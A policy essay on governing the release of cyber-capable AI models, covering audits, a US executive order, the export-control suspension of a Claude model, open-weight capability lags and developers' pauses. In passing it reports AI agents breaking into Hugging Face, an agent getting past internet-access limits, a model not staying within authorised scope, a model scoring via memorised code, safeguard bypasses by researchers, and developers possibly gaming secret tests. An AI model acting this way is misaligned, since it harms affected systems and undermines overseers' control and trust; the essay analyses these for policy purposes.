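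The developers' advantage also has limits. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such incidents. That weakens the developers' case against outside oversight, but it also limits what auditors can promise, because they can't certify that a safeguard works if nobody knows how to build one that does.

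The objection does little to weaken the argument from legitimacy if the work is divided sensibly. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone shut down a hospital. But a developer's researchers have no special authority to decide how much of that risk is acceptable in exchange for faster repair of other software, or whose software should be repaired first, because these are not technical questions.

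Delay harms defenders, which is a reason not to require an audit before any release. Public disclosure and funded research access need not cause any delay. A company can publish its false-alarm rate on the day it releases a model, and researchers can study the model while the first customers use it. An audit can also take place during a restricted release. Auditors could have worked during the two months between the Mythos announcement and the release of Fable 5 without delaying any patches.

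Auditors can do much of their work even earlier if they examine the company's security and decision-making as well as each model, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Writing the rules will probably take longer than applying them. One of Schneier's readers complained that legislators can spend six months on a product that changes profoundly within three. Rules about who must be told what, and who may inspect, should go out of date more slowly than rules about what a particular model can do.

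The last objection is that a democracy cannot vote on every model, but it does not vote on every drug or aircraft either. Elected legislators set the standard and create a body to apply it, and voters can replace the legislators. People consent to this procedure rather than to each result. As another of Schneier's readers observed, there is never enough protection for everyone, so some people will still have to wait, but the procedure gives them a way to challenge their place in the queue.

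That answer works only if the procedure is public. The US testing framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted, so Americans could not know what standard their government applied. The answer is also incomplete for people outside the country that makes the decision. Readers of The Globe and Mail depend on software that Anthropic's model can attack, but most of them cannot vote in the United States. The argument from legitimacy therefore leads to a call for international coordination, which would be the hardest of the essay's proposals to carry out.

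Schneier himself soon lost hope of this, writing in June in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the world has no mechanism for acting together on the necessary scale and that banning any one model would only gain a little time. By the end of July he considered it futile to limit models to selected users, because anyone could get free models with similar abilities. If he is right, it matters much less who controls a particular release, but the case for publishing error rates and giving defenders access would remain and may even be stronger.

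He proposes instead that governments fund AI that the public controls. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, had already argued in March that accountable agencies should develop such models, so that political oversight would govern how they work. This would address the legitimacy argument more fully than any audit, but only for the models the agencies built, so Canadians would still have no say over Anthropic's.

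## The case for government review before release

Lie and Schneier did not settle who may stop a release. A government can, and it may also know things about the danger that nobody else does. How much harm a model could do depends partly on who would use it and against what. A developer can measure how often its model breaks into a browser, but it can't see which hospital networks a foreign intelligence service has already entered, or which attacks that service has tried and failed to carry out. Intelligence agencies sometimes know these things, but secrecy rules stop them from sharing most of it with a company or an auditor.

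Governments also have a duty to defend the systems at risk. They run some of these systems themselves, and voters will blame them for a power failure even if a private company owns the power station. Early access to a model gives officials time to use it to find flaws in public networks, order agencies to install patches and warn the operators of private infrastructure. An auditor who learned that a model could attack water-treatment software could do little more than tell the developer.

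A company can hold back only its own models, and an auditor's report does not bind any developer. A government can set the same terms for every developer on its territory, so a careful company need not lose customers to a careless one. Its officials answer to voters, at least indirectly, which gives some of the people at risk a say. Even Anthropic, on the day the government forced its newest models offline, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

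Government testing may also be manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined a proposal to make it compulsory. It counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that officials could assess so few companies more quickly and independently than a new private industry of assessors could. The proposal would not let the testers block a release, though, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The rule would have force only if the testing agency had enough staff and tools to finish on time.

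Classified knowledge alone justifies consulting the government but not letting it decide. The case for letting it decide rests on its duty and authority, and the United States spent the second half of 2026 trying out both. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) points out that this happened under a president who had promised to free AI from government constraints.

### Executive Order 14409

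President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review of cyber-capable models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones.

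The government had to build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and technology advisers and other defence officials.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered frontier model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure, and the government helps the developer choose them. The order sets no minimum wait between giving these partners the model and launching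 it publicly.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, so it does not rule out the government requiring one under other laws. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already hold under those laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

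Section 2 sets out the duty to defend infrastructure. In it, Trump told CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had largely missed these kinds of organisation. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which patches come first. He attached no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

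An earlier version of the order would have allowed a 90-day preview, according to the Miami Herald. Trump was due to sign on 21 May but postponed, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the paper.

A 90-day review would have taken up a quarter to a half of the time that Anthropic expected many other companies to need to catch up. Defenders would lose much less time to a one-month review, but testers would also have less time to work, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a month may be too short to identify the risks. OpenAI needed several days to reach even a provisional view of its own model, Astra.

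### Testing by CAISI

The government was testing models before Trump signed the order, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

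Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can measure what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. This lets officials use their classified knowledge of current threats when they test the model.

But CAISI cannot stop a release, and the public learns little about what the unit finds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House curbed the unit's public reporting in June.

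The order also gave CAISI a smaller role than its experience might suggest. Trump included NIST among the bodies to consult on the review's design, but not among those that advise the NSA's director on the determination. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

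### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

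The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known time the US has used export controls this way.

The Commerce Department ordered the suspension, but its reason is less clear. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. He did not explain why these two models needed restricting, and his department declined to comment on the letter.

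Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of the suspension. It says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic does not say who passed the report to the government or suggest that Amazon asked for the suspension.

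Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If those results are right, the suspension removed an ability that attackers could easily have found in other models. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself while its main product was offline.

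On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it disagreed with the department, which had judged them inadequate.

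Lutnick gave more than one reason for lifting the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him on an official assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The German broadcaster DW reports that in his letter he also cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, it is unclear how much an alleged link to China or competitive pressure affected the reversal.

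The episode supports part of the case for government review. Officials acted on new evidence within days of the launch and got a company that disagreed with them to comply the same evening, which no auditor could have done.

The government also used its power poorly. A rule based on nationality cut off American hospitals and banks along with everyone else, because Anthropic delivers the model over the internet to people it can't identify. The problem was the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before anyone withdraws a model. The government already had early access, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

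Anthropic has begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The government might well disagree, but it would have to say which criteria it disagreed on.

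### Approval of customers

The power to decide when a model is released is separate from the power to decide who gets it. In the spring, before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 at the end of June. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of users whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, describes the government as vetting those first users. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

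On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the choice of customers through a programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, repeats the claim that officials were already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026) summarises the same report more cautiously, describing a move towards a central body whose approval developers would need before adding partners.

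An official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement about GPT-5.6, unless a company that yields to a request has still made its own decision. The extent of the Gold Eagle programme is uncertain because CNBC relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed at the launch of GPT-5.6 that the government had influenced who received the model.

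### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and two days later a White House official said it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said only participating companies would receive the details.

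On 9 September more than two dozen groups asked Trump to publish the review's standards, its structure and how it works in practice. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some of this information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress.

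As of early December, there were no reports that the framework had been published. Meanwhile, the White House had relied more on self-policing by the companies, through the voluntary accord six of them signed in September. Officials may reveal more in a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) expects 120 days after Trump's 4 October announcement, or about the beginning of February 2027.

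The government has a sound reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to fail them if it wanted to stay under the threshold. An adversary might also learn from the tests which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the length of a review, the right to an explanation or the rules for choosing partners.

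Tech Policy Press contrasts the arrangement with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria or invites comment, and leaves records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Another article in Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise based on export controls for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed to decide which products need closer review. Officials could publish a similar first screen for AI models, based on computing power or general capability, and keep the detailed cyber tests classified. Developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

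Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's reporting that officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer that expects to come near the threshold next year has to plan without knowing where it is, while its biggest rivals have read the rules. It may also lose investors or customers who fear that a review will delay its model. The largest developers arguably still bear most of the burden, since only they are likely to build a model that crosses the threshold. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

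### The NSA's position

The order appears to have the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide whether a given model has reached it. The wording is ambiguous, since the director's "determination" could refer to either task or both. The think tank IAPS reads it as a decision about individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director does both, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes.

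The government will miss dangerous models if it sets the threshold for review too high, and will delay models that give attackers no additional help if it sets the threshold too low. The agency that chose the threshold will have difficulty noticing either error, and outsiders can't correct it if they can't see the benchmark.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess models. These centres are private or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Officials with security clearance would make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud-computing services in a similar way.

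These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved, so the federation thinks the extra time and cost would be manageable. Their contracts limit outside work, and they would take no money from the developers they assess.

But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of the agency whose judgement they were supposed to check. Separately, the Federation of American Scientists calls for a new research centre under the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Such a laboratory could give a second opinion from outside the defence establishment, though the government would first have to build it.

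Another worry, which outside assessors would not remove, is that the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. A model that finds unknown vulnerabilities is useful for both. If NSA staff found a software flaw during the 30 days, they could report it to the software's maker to be patched, or keep it secret to use against an adversary. Keeping it secret would leave everyone who runs the software exposed.

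The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model during the preview, but leaves the details to a framework that has not been published. The order's text does not require the NSA to pass on the flaws it finds. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the NSA has its own reasons for wanting early access, besides protecting hospitals.

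The NSA is one of the few bodies that can judge how much a model would help a skilled state attacker, and it learned to do so through its offensive work. That is a good reason to have the NSA run the tests, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision. A rule that flaws found during a review go to the clearinghouse by default would do little to hinder its testing.

### Political favour and de facto licensing

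Government review also gives politicians a way to reward friends and punish opponents. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but he warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the administration could use the order's vague criteria against companies it is in conflict with.

Anthropic was already in such a conflict with the Defense Department, which had been fighting in court since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Anthropic had been singled out as a public example of what the government could do.

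Adam Conner, who made the same charge in Lawfare, takes the worry further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress. He writes that under secret rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical.

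The evidence that politics drove the June suspension is mixed. Conner concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI's model too, but it did so with a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties. The secrecy makes the suspicion impossible to settle, even for officials who acted in good faith, because nobody can compare the two decisions with a common standard.

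Conner's phrase "de facto licensing" describes the combined effect of these steps. No single step is a licence, but together they let the government set the standard, influence who gets a model early and approve its general release. Developers can refuse to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) likewise concludes that the administration built the kind of licensing regime it had disclaimed ten days earlier.

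Section 3(c) is consistent with this description, because it limits only what the order authorises, and the export controls rested on other laws. The arrangement lacks the protections that a formal licensing system would normally offer. Unlike a drug maker under the 1938 law, an AI developer has no firm date for an answer. It also has no published test to meet and no stated right to reasons. Section 5 rules out basing a court claim on the order.

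Some critics of the arrangement accept much of the case for government power. Conner wants Congress to consider letting the president temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could still act as fast as they did on 12 June, but they would have to give reasons a judge could assess.

A law of this kind would not help people in other countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models in early July. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Conner lists it as an open question whether the secret framework lets developers share their models with foreign governments. A Canadian hospital that runs the same software as an American one might therefore have to wait for a decision in Washington before it could search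 for the same flaws.

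## The case for wide release, and how much time restriction buys

Anyone who can keep a model from attackers can also keep it from that Canadian hospital. Supporters of wide release think restriction is a bad trade because it shuts out most defenders and delays attackers by only a few months. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how long the delay is.

### Who is left out

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, a tiny share of those that Anthropic thought would need such tools. Volunteer developers outside the programme could receive a report from someone who had the model, but they couldn't use the model to check their own code before publishing it. Small hospitals don't have staff who can spend two months lobbying for access.

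The Chinese developer Z.ai made this argument when it launched its model GLM-5.3 in August. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wanted advanced cyber-defence tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, and that it presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos. Z.ai competes with Anthropic, so the argument is also good for its business. But Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model in July shows that there was a real need for such tools.

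Stanislav Fort, a security researcher, makes the case for wide release in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He founded Aisle, which runs an AI system that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Fort warns that treating this work as dependent on one unreleased model could "concentrate a critical defensive capability behind a single API", meaning one company's paid connection to its model. He argues that most defenders rarely need a complete exploit. They need to find flaws, discard mistaken reports and write patches, and cheap models can already do much of this if someone builds a good system around them. Cheap models can also search far more code for the same money, so he expects many of them searching everywhere to find more bugs than one stronger model. Aisle sells expertise in building such systems, so Fort also has a commercial reason to think the model matters less than the system.

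Open weights have practical advantages for a defender. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't later change or withdraw it. Fable 5's users lost access to their model overnight in June, but a downloaded copy would have kept running. Open-weight models also tend to cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2.

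Wide release would also remove the power to decide who gets access. Whoever holds that power can choose which bank gets protection before its competitors, or which country waits. Lie and Schneier want outsiders to supervise it, and Conner wants courts to. With wide release, nobody would have to trust the gatekeeper or its supervisors.

One weakness in this case is that organisations can get patches for the flaws a model finds without having access to the model. A hospital that runs Windows gets Microsoft's patches whether or not it has ever used Mythos Preview. Exclusion harms the hospital more where its software is obscure, or where the flaw lies in how its own staff have set up the network, because nobody on Anthropic's list is likely to look there.

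The larger objection is that publishing a model gives it to attackers on the same day, permanently. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a rival of GLM's developer, but AISI also found little resistance in the open-weight models it tested, and anyone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes how one criminal running a model on their own machines could manage a team of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, with no provider able to notice.

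Before openly releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai held them back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners during that time. So Z.ai also acted as a gatekeeper, though for a much shorter time than Anthropic.

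### Aisle's test of the Mythos findings

If public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting it would have gained no time. Fort tested this within two days of the announcement. He extracted the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to a set of smaller, cheaper models, most of them open-weight. The models could not run code or use tools, and they answered in a single reply.

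Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and explained that it handled data from the network, including a length that the sender chooses. All eight identified that the function could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Most of the models he later tried on the repaired function wrongly called it vulnerable too.

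The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain from the missing check to the crash. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort also asked how the models would attack FreeBSD. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview had split the attack across 15 requests. None of the smaller models suggested this, though several proposed other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test.

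Anthropic's Mythos Preview had to search for the OpenBSD flaw, whereas Fort gave his models the right function and often a hint. One hint was to "consider wraparound behavior", which comes close to naming the cause of the OpenBSD crash. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. But he argues that a well-built system narrows the search before the model sees any code.

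Aisle's track record is better evidence for that answer than the test is. By Fort's count, its system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, using models from several developers. In a discussion of the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he says Aisle found six unknown flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, after Mythos had scanned it and found one. This is a company's account of its own success, and curl is only one program, but the record makes it hard to believe that only Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in April.

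Well-organised attackers could presumably have built something similar, so the restriction probably did little to limit their ability to find flaws. It did more to limit their ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which Fort concedes may depend more on frontier models. Anthropic gave the model's skill at this as a main reason for withholding it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions a second independent replication and notes that neither replication calls into question the model's overall performance.

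### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI published its first estimate of the gap in July. It tested models on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

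On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the network test, The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap with closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model in the study, less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network test it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

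In the United States, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, again a gap of four months. But Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its own estimate how soon open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

At first they fell far short. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot model released in July. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which suggests that it could compromise a small, poorly defended network if someone first gave it access.

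Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Kimi K3 had scored 32% in the joint test, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, a figure from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. That was sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June.

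Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, using an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The newest figure comes from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in December in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Citing AISI's work, he puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

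These figures agree fairly well, but the tests behind them share a weakness. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the tests suggest.

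The lag may also be longer for the attacks that matter most. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining advantage of closed models mostly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge.

The lag also depends on developers' choices, because it lasts until someone publishes the weights. In November, Alibaba chose not to publish those of its newest model. The Decoder also says that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, might help explain Kimi K3's results. If rivals do learn this way, keeping exploit-writing out of public models slows them as well as attackers.

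Meanwhile, the closed models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, the developers now have new capabilities to restrict, and the race to patch starts again with each such model.

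### A hypothetical race between patches and rivals

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw on the day the restricted release begins. The software's maker takes three months to issue a patch, and most operators install it within another six, so they are protected by month nine. If a comparable open-weight model appears after four to seven months, they spend two to five months exposed to anyone who downloads it and finds the same flaw. The table changes one assumption at a time.

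| Assumption | Patch available | Most operators protected | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | Month 3 | Month 9 | 2 to 5 months |
| No restriction on the model | Month 3 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Operators install the patch within 1 month | Month 3 | Month 4 | None |
| The maker needs 6 months | Month 6 | Month 12 | 5 to 8 months |
| The partner finds the flaw 2 months later | Month 5 | Month 11 | 4 to 7 months |
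| The rival model takes 10 months | Month 3 | Month 9 | None |
| Attackers learn of the flaw from the patch | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |

In the starting example, restriction removes four to seven months of exposure but still leaves most operators open to attack for a while. The row for unrestricted release probably overstates the exposure, though. If everyone had the model, more defenders would be searching for flaws, and some would find and fix ones that no partner had looked for. The example also assumes that attackers with a comparable model will find the flaw at once, but they may take months or never find it.

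The time operators take to install patches makes the most difference. If they installed them within a month, even the shortest lag would be long enough. But if attackers can work from the patch itself, the lag hardly matters, because they can start developing an exploit as soon as the patch is released. This was already a problem before Mythos. NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days.

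The figures suggest that three months is optimistic for many software makers. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported, though some makers had presumably had little time to respond. Z.ai also has a backlog. It counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects before it launched GLM-5.3, and had publicly disclosed 53 of them.

Those counts cover only what the maker does. Haigh's advice that operators patch within hours, not days, doesn't show how quickly they actually patch. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a commentator who says that security cameras, door controls and building systems have sparse patching schedules, but he gives no figure. The six months in the example is therefore an assumption, and the right number surely differs between a browser that updates itself and a hospital's door locks.

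### What a short lead means for each view

Holding a model back does little good unless defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. That is a real head start, though the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed. If a company had simply kept the model to itself, hospitals would have gained only a few months with fewer attacks.

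Government review has to fit inside the same few months. If partners wait while officials test a model, a 30-day preview uses between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead. An audit that outlasts the lead can still show whether the developer's safeguards work, but it can't keep the capability from attackers who have downloaded an equivalent model.

A short lead gives supporters of wide release a good argument for bringing in many more defenders early, but a weaker one for publishing the weights on the first day, since a few months are enough to fix some of the worst flaws. The maker in the example could not have issued a patch within Z.ai's two weeks. But a water company that gains access in month five of a six-month head start benefits very little from it. When Anthropic opened its verification programme to security teams on 6 October, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3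 for about a month.

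## How company judgement has held up in 2026

While a new closed model is ahead of its open-weight rivals, its developer makes most of the decisions about it. Critics think developers judge badly because they are under commercial pressure and don't see everything their own systems do. Defenders can answer that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly stopped work or held back models they could have sold.

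According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were expected to offer shares to the public soon, just as they disagreed about whether to slow down. A long delay would worry investors, but so would a serious break-in. The wish to please investors can therefore make a company careful about dangers that investors would hear about, but it does less to make the company careful about those that nobody outside would notice.

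### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI lost time and money by pausing some of its research in August. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in its research systems on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to restart, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In mid-August, many tasks were still on hold until more secure systems were available. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

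According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes an X post in which Sam Altman said the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety work.

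On 31 August, Anthropic announced in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A few days earlier, it had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got past limits on its internet access, Press Trust of India reported. Later that month the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

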